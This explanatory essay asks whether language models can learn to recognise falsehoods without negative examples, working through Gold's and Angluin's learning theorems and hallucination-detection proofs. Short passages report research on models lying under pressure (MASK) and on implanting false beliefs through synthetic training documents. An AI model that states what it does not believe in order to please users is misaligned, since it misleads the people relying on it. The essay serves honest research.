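# Can Language Models Learn to Recognize Falsehood Without Negative Examples?

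## What it means to learn falsehood without negative examples

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage will continue. Most of that text has no labels showing which sentences are true, yet users expect the finished system to tell true statements from false ones. Learning theorists, who have studied a closely related problem since the 1960s, distinguish two kinds of evidence. A *positive example* is a statement that the learner receives because it is true. A *negative example* is a false statement that the learner receives labeled as false.

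A model's training text might include many true sentences about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of Italy is Rome", but not "The capital of France is Rome", which *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example of a falsehood. Countless true sentences are also missing from the text, so absence alone doesn't show that this one is false. A learner might infer from seeing each country paired with one city that every other city is wrong. This rule works for France but fails for South Africa, which has three capitals, and the text need not contain any statement of where the rule holds.

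### Three kinds of training text

Much depends on what the text contains besides truths.

| Training text | What it holds about France | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only truths | "Paris" wherever the capital comes up | None |
| Unmarked falsehoods | Mostly "Paris", sometimes "Rome", with no sign that "Rome" is wrong | None |
| Marked falsehoods | "Rome" also appears, with a label or comment that it is wrong | Some |

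"Without negative examples" can describe text that contains only truths or text that contains unmarked falsehoods, and these pose different problems. A learner trained only on truths has to judge false sentences without having seen any. If the text contains unmarked falsehoods, the learner may see both "Paris" and "Rome" given as answers to the same question. It may copy the error, but the conflict is also a clue, since errors may be rarer than truths and may tend to appear alongside other errors. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for this clustering in a corpus of news articles whose annotators had labelled every event mention. Of the mentions labelled as certainly true or certainly false, 2.09% were false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so this is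 only a rough guide to how false statements cluster.

The effect of labelled falsehoods is clearest in theory. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study an idealized learner that must decide whether a language model ever produces a false statement. They prove that, in this setting, the learner can always do so with labelled falsehoods but rarely with true statements alone. The result belongs to a line of theorems that E. Mark Gold began in 1967.

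Ordinary web text mixes all of these conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that large training corpora often contain numerous factual errors. They also contain fact-checks, errata and lists of popular misconceptions, which are negative examples in prose. A model that rejects a well-known myth may have worked out that the myth is false, or it may have seen the correction many times in training. Karbasi and colleagues treat the text of early training as positive examples only and deliberately leave out errors, so that flawed data can't explain their impossibility result. That assumption is sensible for a proof, but it simplifies what real models learn from.

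### How a model learns from text

Developers build a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The *next-token loss* at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and "Paris" follows, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 it would be about 0.69. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the average loss down. For whole texts, the same objective is

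L(q) = E[−log q(x)],

where x is a text drawn from the training distribution p, and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it. The loss is lowest when q equals p, that is, when the model reproduces the frequencies of its training text.

This formula has no term for truth. Training still makes falsehoods less probable, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one, so raising the probability of "Paris" lowers the total for other tokens. But true continuations that writers seldom use, such as "on the Seine", lose probability in the same way. And if 2% of the sentences that name the French capital name Rome, the model with the lowest loss reproduces that error by giving "Rome" a probability of 2%.

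The formula may also explain why a warning in a text can be weaker than a label in a proof. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented a false claim as fact. In one variation, a notice at the top of each document stated that it was synthetic and meant to instil a false belief. The notice weakened the model's acceptance of blatant falsehoods, such as an inverse-cube law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model could identify such documents as untrustworthy when asked. The paper leaves open whether the model failed to use this ability during training or absorbed the claims regardless. Either way, training on a document raises the probability of the sentences in it, including any false claims that a notice warns about.

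The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *post-training* as techniques applied after a model's initial training, or pretraining. Developers train the model further on answers they have chosen, on people's preferences between answers, or on rewards for good results. When a rater prefers "Paris" to "Rome", the model receives something close to a negative example, although a preference can also reflect tone or length. Kalai and colleagues say this stage reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also argue that it can keep models guessing confidently, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

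### Four abilities

To say that a model recognizes a falsehood can mean that it

- gives the false statement a low probability,
- does not produce the statement in its own answers,
- classifies the statement as false when someone asks, or
- carries an internal signal that separates the statement from true ones.

Researchers usually look for an internal signal with a *probe*, a simple classifier, often a linear one, that takes a model's activations as input. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on activations from statements whose truth they know, then test it on new statements. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information that correlates with truth (later papers use the term "truth directions"), though the model may not use that information. The probe's training set includes labelled falsehoods, so the probe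 learns from negative examples even if the model did not.

A model can have one of these abilities and lack another. The simplest example is a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, which Kalai and colleagues note never makes an error. It will never say that Rome is the capital of France, but it also can't classify that statement as true or false.

A model can also use a claim that it is able to identify as false. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents about the false law of gravity. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when they asked it to criticize a text containing it. A model with the same inconsistency about capitals would send a traveller to Rome to visit the French parliament, but would correct a schoolbook that called Rome the capital of France.

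A model can find a statement improbable without expressing doubt in its answers. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tests a model of classical Chinese on real and invented historical events. The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable it finds a text, was 2.39 times as high for the invented events, but it did not express more uncertainty about them. It even used more words of doubt on questions it could answer, because such words are a rhetorical convention in classical texts. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found a similar mismatch for grammar. They compared the probabilities that 21 models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with the models' answers to direct questions about the same sentences. Both methods scored well but agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25,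 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That figure does not carry over to facts such as capitals, but there too a model's answers may not reflect the probabilities it assigns.

The widest gaps appear between a model's internal signals and its answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines knowledge of a fact such as (France, capital, Paris) by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one, such as "Paris" with "London", and counting how often a score ranks the correct answer higher. The score can be the probability of generating the answer, the probability that the model calls the answer true when asked, or the output of a probe. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus with the same code as a BMW engine. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a generation probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Generation probability ranked three of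 eight pairs correctly, the probability of calling the answer true ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best score based on outputs.

Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge is hidden. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) But scoring conclusions by how strongly the model favored "yes" over "no" already gave an AUROC of 0.89. The model favored "yes" less strongly for invalid conclusions, and moving the cut-off between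 the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a larger model of the same family, the probe's advantage over this score shrank to 0.008. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They also report that, when models write free answers, a classifier using ten surface features of the text can match or beat a probe.

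*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested a model on clinical cases. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The paper treats this difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its output. However, the AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones, while the 45.1% depends on a particular cut-off. A model can rank cases very well and still miss many hazards if its cut-off is badly placed.

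Misconceptions are the harder case. According to *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), asking a model how likely an answer is to be true works about as well as an internal measure on three standard question sets, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, asking the model gets an AUROC of 0.48, against 0.93 for the internal measure. The model gives wrong answers with high confidence on this test, and changing the cut-off would not help.

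### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthfulness* means saying what is true, and *honesty* means saying what one believes. Applying the definition of honesty to a language model requires an account of what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. For example, a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the French capital.

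A model that consistently treats Rome as France's capital, and says so, is honest but wrong. If it plans routes to Paris but writes "Rome" in a brochure because a client wants it, it is dishonest. If it believes the capital is Rome but writes "Paris" to please its user, its statement is true but could still count as a lie under Ren and colleagues' definition, which covers any statement that differs from the speaker's belief and aims to make someone accept it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which a speaker lies only when giving an untrue answer while knowing the correct one.

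The distinction between accuracy and honesty matters because a model can improve in one without improving in the other. Across 27 models from early 2025 or before, Ren and colleagues found that training compute correlated strongly with the accuracy of beliefs (0.87) and negatively with honesty under pressure (−0.60). Researchers also need to know what a model believes before they can measure its honesty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that the concept of honesty otherwise has no operational definition.

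### What each kind of evidence can show

Proofs give the firmest answers, but they concern the least realistic learners. Karbasi and colleagues represent each possible world as the set of statements true in it, and the learner must work out enough about the actual world to spot a model's errors. The learner has unlimited computation and eventually receives every true statement. It only has to be right from some unknown point onwards. If even this learner fails, more data and faster computers will not enable a real one to succeed at the same task. But the learner in the proof must succeed in every world of a given collection and for every order of examples. A real model only needs to succeed in one world, whose facts may follow patterns that make the task easier.

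In training experiments, researchers can control which falsehoods a model sees, but the models tend to be small. Ravfogel and colleagues derive their main theory from a single-layer transformer (the transformer is the standard design for language models) trained on sequences of four tokens. "Truth" there means the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in the training data. Such a model can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that the same mechanism operates in a system trained on the web, where a popular error may appear more often than the truth. Slocum and colleagues used a far larger model, but they added their falsehoods after it had finished pretraining and post-training on other text.

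Measurements on large models have the opposite weakness, since outsiders seldom know what those models learned from. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. For 27 of them, the developers had published the trained model but little about how they made it. Of those 27, 23 disclosed the amount of training data, but none met the criterion for disclosing which domains it came from. One exception is *Apertus 1.5* (2026), whose training datasets can all be downloaded. Even then, researchers would have to search that data for corrections of a given falsehood before saying that the model had recognized it without negative examples.

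Honesty training is the closest to practice and the hardest to interpret. It can teach a model new facts, make it more likely to say "I don't know", or shift its threshold for answering "yes", and a higher test score may reflect any of these. Villuri and colleagues saw such a threshold shift without any training. Four worked examples in the prompt raised their small model's accuracy from 50% to 82% while largely preserving the order in which it ranked the conclusions. Accuracy alone could not distinguish this shift from an improved ability to tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

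## Proofs that true statements alone are not enough

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit* grew partly out of the question of how children learn to speak, but its mathematics applies to statements of any kind. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the model and the forty years of work that followed. A *language* in Gold's sense is a set of strings. The strings may be the grammatical sentences of French or factual claims, in which case a language can be the set of all claims that are true in one possible world. The learner knows the candidate languages in advance and must work out from examples which one is the *target language* K.

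Gold compared two ways of supplying the examples. A *text* for K is an endless sequence of positive examples, meaning members of K, in which every member appears at least once, in any order and with any number of repetitions. A *complete presentation*, which Gold's abstract calls an "informant", goes through all strings and labels each one as inside or outside K, so it eventually includes every negative example as well.

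After each example, the learner names one candidate language as its guess. It *identifies K in the limit* if, from some point on, it names K every time, though it may never detect that it has reached this point. Any single language is trivial to identify, because a learner could name that language whatever the data. The question is therefore whether one learner can succeed for every language in a collection. This is easy for some collections, such as the collection of all finite sets of strings, where the learner can guess the set of strings it has seen so far. Once every member of K has appeared, the guess is correct and no longer changes.

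### Gold's theorem

Gold proved that no learner can succeed if the collection contains all the finite sets and an infinite one. The smaller collection of {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set ℕ of all natural numbers, shows why. Let the number n stand for the statement "The lighthouse lamp burned on night n". In the world {1, 2, 3}, the lamp burns on only the first three nights, while in the world ℕ it burns every night. The text reports only nights when the lamp burned. Reports may repeat and arrive in any order, so the learner can't conclude from a long wait without news of night 4 that the lamp didn't burn that night.

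Suppose some learner could identify every language in this collection. An adversary who knows how the learner works could then build a text on which it fails.

| Stage | The adversary shows | It moves on when the learner guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, … | {1} |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, … | {1, 2} |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3, … | {1, 2, 3} |
| n | n, n, n, … | {1, 2, …, n} |

Every stage must end. If stage 3 went on forever, the sequence would contain only 1, 2 and 3, so it would be a text for {1, 2, 3}. A learner that can identify {1, 2, 3} must eventually guess it, and the adversary then moves to stage 4. Since every stage ends, the whole sequence contains every natural number and is a text for ℕ. But on this text the learner guesses {1}, later {1, 2}, later {1, 2, 3}, and so on. It never settles on ℕ, which contradicts the supposition.

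The argument places no limit on the learner's memory or computing power. The adversary can work out the whole text beforehand, because a learner is a fixed rule that turns data into guesses.

The learner could avoid this trap by guessing ℕ from the start, but then it would fail in every finite world. Suppose the lamp burned for three nights and the learner guesses that it burns every night. Every report it receives will concern nights 1, 2 or 3 and agree with the guess. The learner will eventually see an item that its guess omits from K, but no true statement will conflict with a guess that contains all of K and something more. Lange and colleagues write that an overgeneralized hypothesis "cannot be detected from text". Similarly, a learner that takes both Paris and Lyon to be capitals of France can read every true sentence of the form "X is the capital of France" without finding a contradiction.

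A learner given a complete presentation avoids this difficulty. It guesses ℕ until it sees a night labeled dark, then guesses all the nights before the earliest dark night it has seen. If the lamp went out after night 3, the learner eventually sees night 4 labeled dark, and its guess is correct from then on.

Gold's general result covers every *countable* collection, meaning one whose languages we can list as L₁, L₂, L₃, .... The learner guesses the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language listed before K disagrees with K about at least one string, and that string's label eventually rules the language out. Only finitely many languages come before K, so the learner eventually settles on K.

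The problem in the lighthouse example does not depend on its finite worlds. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a version in which every language is infinite. The candidates are evenly spaced sequences of integers, some with a lowest member and some running in both directions. The adversary shows the integers from −1 upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −1 up". It then adds −2 and carries on upwards until the learner guesses "everything from −2 up", and so on. The finished text contains every integer, yet the learner never settles on the set of all integers.

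According to the abstract of Gold's paper, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner can identify all context-sensitive languages from a complete presentation, but no learner can identify even the far smaller class of regular languages from a text. Regular languages are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognize.

### Tell-tales

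In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can identify a collection of languages from text exactly when every language in the collection has a *tell-tale*. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set T of members of L such that no language L′ in the collection contains all of T and is a proper subset of L (T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L).

In the lighthouse collection, {3} is a tell-tale for {1, 2, 3}, because every candidate that contains 3 also contains 1 and 2. But ℕ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of nights has a latest night m, and the world {1, 2, …, m} contains the whole set and is smaller than ℕ. This one missing tell-tale makes the collection unlearnable. If ℕ were removed, a learner could succeed by guessing that the lamp burned up to the latest night reported.

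Lange and colleagues sketch why a learner needs tell-tales. Suppose the learner identifies L. Then after some finite run of examples from L, no further members of L will change its guess. Otherwise the adversary could show all of L while repeatedly slipping in examples that change the guess, and the learner would never settle. Let T be the set of strings in that run, and suppose that some smaller language L′ within L also contained T. The adversary could begin a text for L′ with the same run and continue with the rest of L′. All of those strings also belong to L, so the learner would keep guessing L and fail on L′. So no such L′ exists, and T is a tell-tale.

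In the other direction, a learner can use tell-tales to decide when to risk a large guess. It picks the first language on the list that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale has appeared in full. Once the learner settles on a language L with tell-tale T, the text for K contains T, so T ⊆ K, and L contains the whole text, so K ⊆ L. By the definition of a tell-tale, K can't be a proper subset of L, so the two are equal.

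If the learner has to be a computer program, it also needs a way to find the tell-tales. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that their existence alone is not sufficient. According to Lange and colleagues, a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale is enough, even if it never signals that a list is complete. However, the program may then act on part of a tell-tale and guess too large a language. For some learnable collections, no program can avoid such guesses along the way.

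Karbasi and colleagues describe Angluin's theorem as largely an impossibility result, because very few collections satisfy her condition. But a small change to a collection can determine whether it is learnable. Angluin studied patterns built from letters and repeated blocks, such as "a, then some number of copies of bc". A learner can identify the whole class of such patterns from text if every block must appear at least once, but no learner can if blocks may also appear zero times and the alphabet has at least two letters. When every block must appear, any given string fits only finitely many patterns. Angluin called this property *finite thickness* and proved it sufficient for learning from text.

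### From identifying a world to checking a model

Karbasi and colleagues apply this theory to language models by representing everything a model can output as a set G. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K, even one false statement among infinitely many true ones. At each step, a detector receives one more true statement. It can then check finitely many times whether a statement belongs to a particular candidate world or to G, before answering whether the model as a whole hallucinates. The detector succeeds if, for every K in the collection, every text for K and every possible G, its answers are all correct from some point on.

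They prove that a detector exists for a countable collection exactly when a learner can identify that collection from text. The easier half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector:

1. At step t, pass the new example to the identifier and take its current guess for K.
2. Go through the first t statements in some fixed list of all statements.
3. If any of them belongs to G but not to the guessed language, answer "hallucinates". Otherwise answer "does not hallucinate".

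After some finite time, the guess equals K and stays equal to K. If G lies inside K, step 3 never raises an alarm from then on. If G contains a false statement, the detector finds it at every step once the guess equals K and t has passed the statement's position in the fixed list.

The other half turns a detector into an identifier by testing each candidate world as if it were a language model. At step t, the identifier takes the candidates among L₁, …, L_t that contain every example so far. For each one, it runs a copy of the detector with that candidate in place of G. It then guesses the first candidate on the list for which the detector reports no hallucination.

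This works because every candidate ahead of K on the list is eventually ruled out. If a candidate lacks some member of K, that member eventually appears in the text and rules the candidate out. If it contains all of K and something more, the detector eventually reports it as a hallucinating model, because part of it lies outside K. K itself contains every example, and the detector eventually clears it. Since only finitely many candidates come before K, after a finite time they have all been permanently ruled out, K has been cleared, and K is the first candidate left.

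The second half also shows that detection is hard because a working detector would expose over-general guesses, which positive examples can't do. In the lighthouse example, suppose the model asserts that the lamp burned every night, so G is ℕ. The adversary repeats "night 1" until the detector answers "hallucinates", which it eventually must because the lamp may have burned only on that night. The adversary then repeats "night 2" until the detector gives that answer again, and so on. The finished text lists every night, so everything the model asserts is true, but the detector has answered "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

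The theorem also permits detection where tell-tales exist. Let L_i be the multiples of i, so L₂ is the even numbers. The set {i} is a tell-tale for L_i, because if L_d contains i, then d divides i, and L_d contains every multiple of i. A learner can guess the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers it has seen. If K is the even numbers and the text begins 12, 20, 6, the greatest common divisor is 12, then 4, then 2, and it stays at 2 from then on. A model that outputs the multiples of 3 fails a check against that guess at the number 3, while one that outputs the multiples of 4 passes. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly state that no detector exists for this collection, which is their introductory example. The mistake remains in the latest version of the paper but does not affect the theorem.

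*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) relaxes the goal by letting the learner give a short list of guesses at each step. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, every list includes K. In the lighthouse collection, the two guesses "every night" and "every night up to the latest one reported" are enough. But such a list doesn't help a detector, which has to give one verdict. The model that outputs that the lamp always burns is truthful if the first guess is right and hallucinates if the second is right.

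### What labelled falsehoods add

When Karbasi and colleagues replace the text with a complete presentation, detection becomes possible for every countable collection. At each step, their detector checks whether G contains any of the statements labeled "false" so far. If it does, the detector outputs "hallucinates", and otherwise "does not hallucinate".

If G lies inside K, G contains no false statement, and the detector is right at every step. If G contains a false statement, a complete presentation includes that statement, with its label, at some finite position. From then on, the detector finds it and answers correctly.

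The proof is short because the detector only looks up statements in a list of known falsehoods. It uses neither the positive labels nor the collection of possible worlds. It also does not generalize, so if the data mark "Milan is the capital of France" as false, that label does not help it detect the error when a model names Rome. The detector succeeds because every falsehood eventually appears in the list.

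The detector's answer "hallucinates" is always correct, because it gives this answer only after finding a labelled falsehood in the model's output. Its answer "does not hallucinate" can be wrong for any finite length of time. If the model makes a single error, the adversary can withhold the label for that error for that long, and the detector has no way to determine that a label is still to come.

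A detector that first identifies K from the labels, as in Gold's result, can catch errors sooner than the lookup detector. Suppose a model outputs the claim that the lamp burned on nights 1, 2, 3 and 100, and the data label night 4 as dark. The lookup detector can't flag the error until it receives the label for night 100. A detector that is given the lighthouse collection can flag it immediately, because in all of these worlds a lamp that has gone out stays out. The label for night 4 therefore settles every later night, but only because the detector was given the possible worlds in advance.

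Karbasi and colleagues conclude from their theorem that negative examples are "critical and fundamentally necessary" for detection. They also see the theorem as support for training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer a model. But the proofs establish this need only for collections without tell-tales, where no quantity of true statements is enough but labels on all statements are. Where tell-tales exist, as with the multiples, a detector needs no negative examples. Neither theorem covers the usual case in practice, a limited batch of expert labels.

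### How far the impossibility reaches

Karbasi and colleagues' detector fails even though they give it unlimited computation and error-free data. They also give it a list of every candidate world in advance, which no real detector has.

Their model also leaves out prompts. They treat this as one more simplification and expect the negative result to carry over to models that answer questions. But people who use a model usually want to know whether one particular answer is true, and the theorem doesn't rule out a detector for that. A detector with a finite list of statements to check can answer "hallucinates" until every statement on the list has appeared in the text, and "does not hallucinate" afterwards. Every true statement appears after finitely many steps and a false one never does, so the detector eventually settles on the right answer. This procedure needs no negative examples and works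 for any collection of worlds. It's useless in practice, because it treats every true statement as false until it appears in the text, but it shows that the impossibility depends on G being infinite.

A deployed model with a limit on answer length can produce only finitely many texts, so the theorem, strictly read, rules out nothing about it. The theorem is relevant to real models only because that number is so large that nobody could wait for every true answer to appear.

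The set G is hard to define for a language model. A model spreads probability over its whole vocabulary at every position, so nearly every string has some chance of appearing, including "The capital of France is Rome". If G contained every string with a probability above zero, almost any model would hallucinate by definition, and detection would be pointless. A researcher would have to choose a probability cut-off, and whether a model counts as hallucinating might depend on that choice.

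Critics of Gold's model have long objected to its assumption that examples arrive in the worst-case order. The thesis *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* criticizes the requirement that the learner succeed on every presentation, "no matter how bizarre or misleading". People who write web pages don't arrange their sentences to mislead a particular learning algorithm. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results also hold for randomly drawn data, so the worst-case assumption may matter less than it appears to.

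The collection of worlds matters more, because the learner fails if even one language lacks a tell-tale. Researchers have long disagreed about what this implies for real learners. In *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, Johnson (2004) describes how researchers have applied the theorem to children. They argue that if a child receives no negative evidence, something innate must keep her from settling on a language that permits too much. Johnson notes that views differ about what exactly the theorem shows.

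A similar argument about language models would be that their design and training must favor some worlds over others. A model restricted to worlds with tell-tales could, in principle, learn from true statements alone. Nobody has shown whether the facts on the web form such a collection. The lighthouse collection is also unusual because none of its statements can report a dark night. If true statements can include denials, a text provides some of the information that negative examples would.

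### Wrong labels, scarce labels and tolerable errors

Karbasi and colleagues end with open questions, including whether detection still works when some labels are wrong, how many negative examples it needs, and whether it gets easier if a small share of false output is acceptable.

Even one wrong label breaks the guarantee for every countable collection. Suppose each statement is labeled once, and two worlds differ only in whether the lamp burned on night 4. If the labels mark night 4 as dark and are otherwise correct, they contain no errors in one world and one error in the other. A model that says the lamp burned that night, and is otherwise truthful, hallucinates in only one of the two worlds. The detector receives the same data in both, so it must be wrong in one. If every pair of worlds differs in many statements, a few wrong labels do less harm because the correct labels outnumber them.

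Unmarked falsehoods in a text can be just as damaging. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers worlds in which every statement is true except one. If the text contains only true statements, the learner can eventually identify the false one by going through all the statements in a fixed order and guessing the first that hasn't yet appeared in the text. But if the text may contain one falsehood, a text that lists every statement is possible in all of these worlds, so the learner cannot tell from it which world it is in.

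Li and colleagues then give the learner pairs of statements, one true and one false, without saying which is which. In the same worlds, every correct pair must contain the one false statement, so the learner can look for the statement missing from the fewest pairs. This works even if finitely many pairs are wrong, and the learner doesn't need to know how many.

Pairs are not always better than true statements alone. If two worlds have no true statements in common, one positive example is enough to tell them apart, but pairs that match a truth from the first world with a truth from the second fit both worlds, no matter how many the learner sees. Li and colleagues prove that, on clean data, a learner can identify some collections from a text but not from pairs, and can identify from a text every collection it can identify from pairs. Learning from pairs also has a limited tolerance for error.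 If the number of wrong pairs may grow without bound as data accumulate, however slowly, any two worlds can produce the same sequence of pairs. In a large body of web text, the number of errors would probably keep growing.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that the data is clean. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) cites a 1994 extension of Gold's model by Jain in which the errors never stop but make up a limited share of the examples. In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (2026), the data need not match any candidate world, which seems closer to the situation of a model trained on the web. Both results concern learners, and neither by itself provides a way to detect false output.

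*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the nearest result on the number of labels needed. It studies how likely a learner is to name the wrong language after seeing n labelled examples drawn at random. For every countable collection, there is a learner for which this probability falls exponentially with n, and no learner can do better unless the collection is trivial. The first half of the equivalence proof shows that a detector could use such a learner. But how fast the probability falls depends on the target and on how the examples are drawn, so the result doesn't give a number of labels that would be enough in every case.

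Accepting a small share of false output, which sounds like the most practical of the three changes, doesn't help in the lighthouse example. For every night, the model outputs the statement that the lamp burned. If the lamp never goes out, all of these statements are true. If it goes out for good after any finite number of nights, all but finitely many are false, so the share of false statements approaches 100%. Even a detector that only had to notice error rates above 99% would have to tell these two cases apart, so the adversary defeats it as before. A tolerance could help only in collections where a small mistake about the world leads to a small share of false statements.

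Anyone who sets such a threshold must also decide whether to count every output or only distinct statements. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, define the hallucination rate of a program that produces statements as the long-run share of steps at which its output is wrong. They point out that a program can keep this rate low by repeating its correct statements often, even if a large fraction of its distinct statements are false. A model that answered "Paris" a thousand times and then made one false claim about each of ten obscure towns would be wrong in about 1% of its outputs, but ten of its eleven distinct statements would be false.

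## When true statements imply which statements are false

The texts in the lighthouse example report only the nights when the lamp burned. Suppose they must report the dark nights too. The world in which the lamp burned on only the first three nights then contains the statements "The lamp burned on night 1", the same for nights 2 and 3, "The lamp was dark on night 4", "The lamp was dark on night 5" and so on without end. The world in which the lamp always burned contains no statements about dark nights, so it no longer includes every statement in the three-night world.

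Gold's adversary depended on that fit. It repeated the reports for nights 1 to 3 until the learner guessed "three nights", then went on to night 4. But those repeated reports are no longer a text for the three-night world, because such a text must also include reports of the dark nights, and the learner can wait for these. Once the adversary has reported that night 4 was dark, it cannot later report that the lamp was burning that night.

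### Worlds that contain every denial

The same reasoning works for statements of any kind. Suppose statements come in pairs, s and its negation ¬s, and every candidate world contains exactly one of each pair. Then no world strictly contains another. If world A were a proper subset of world B, B would contain some statement s that A lacks. A would then contain ¬s, and so would B, because B contains everything in A. But B can't contain both s and ¬s.

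Angluin's condition for learning from true statements alone therefore holds, with the empty set as a tell-tale for every world, because no candidate world strictly contains another. If the collection is countable, the learner can use the same strategy as Gold's learner with labels and name the first world on its list that contains every example so far. Any wrong world listed before the target K must lack some member of K, since otherwise it would strictly contain K. That member eventually appears in the text and rules the wrong world out, so the learner settles on K.

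The textbook chapter *Beyond Identification by Enumeration* studies this strategy for learners of functions. A world of the kind described here is a function, because it assigns "true" or "false" to every statement. As *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* points out, data about a function eventually reveal its value for every input, while a text for a language shows only the inputs whose value is "true". When every falsehood has a true denial, a text also reveals which statements are false. The text is then equivalent to a complete presentation, so the negation argument is a special case of Gold's positive result for labelled examples.

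*Finite Identification with Positive and with Complete Data* considers a stricter goal than identification in the limit, because the learner must commit to a single answer. For infinite collections, this goal may be unreachable even if no language contains another. If the lamp has burned every night so far, it could still go out tomorrow, so the learner can never safely announce that it won't.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection is possible wherever identification from a text is. The preceding argument therefore implies that a detector exists for every countable collection of worlds with full negation, and it needs no labelled falsehoods. It can even use the lookup method from the previous section. The detector keeps a list of the negations of all the true statements it has seen, and answers "hallucinates" if the model can output any of them. If the model can output a falsehood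 s, then ¬s is true and eventually appears in the text, which puts s on the list. The impossibility theorem still holds, but whether detection requires negative examples depends on what the true statements can express.

The detector must be able to match each sentence to its negation, and it must receive the true sentence by itself. If every unmarked pair that Li and colleagues give their learner consisted of a statement and its negation, the pairs would be useless, because such a pair is correct in every possible world.

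### Denials that nobody writes

A text doesn't always need to deny every false statement. The original lighthouse texts mention only nights when the lamp burns, but we can add one sentence to the text for each finite world: "The lamp eventually goes out for good." This is enough, even though it doesn't mention any particular night. Until the sentence appears, the learner can guess that the lamp always burns, and after that, it can guess that the lamp burned only up to the latest night reported.

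But the sentence has to appear in the text. If writers may leave it out, a text from the three-night world can again contain only nights 1 to 3, and the old problem returns. *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) gives a similar example, in which adding two strings makes an unlearnable collection learnable, but the learner fails again if a text may omit part of the language.

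Ordinary text leaves out nearly all denials of false statements. For example, 200 countries with one capital each give 200 true sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y" and 39,800 false ones, because each country can be paired with 199 wrong capitals. A text that met the proof's conditions would have to deny every false one. Writers have a reason to deny that Sydney is the capital of Australia, because people believe it, but they have hardly any reason to deny that Lima is the capital of Australia.

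The proof also assumes that the text contains only truths. A single false statement makes the learner discard K, and the learner never returns to a world it has discarded.

A learner can infer little even from a perfect text if the facts are unconnected. Suppose that whether the lamp burns on one night is independent of whether it burns on any other. There are then too many possible worlds to list, and no learner can identify them all, even from labelled examples. The lookup detector still works, but it catches a model's error only after the denial of that exact statement appears.

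### One capital per country

A true statement can also rule out a false one without mentioning it. If every country has exactly one capital, "The capital of France is Paris" implies that "The capital of France is Rome" is false. With 200 capitals to choose from, each true sentence excludes 199 false ones. Each possible world then assigns one city to each country. Any two worlds disagree about some country, so each contains a true sentence that the other lacks, and the learner can identify the right world from true sentences alone.

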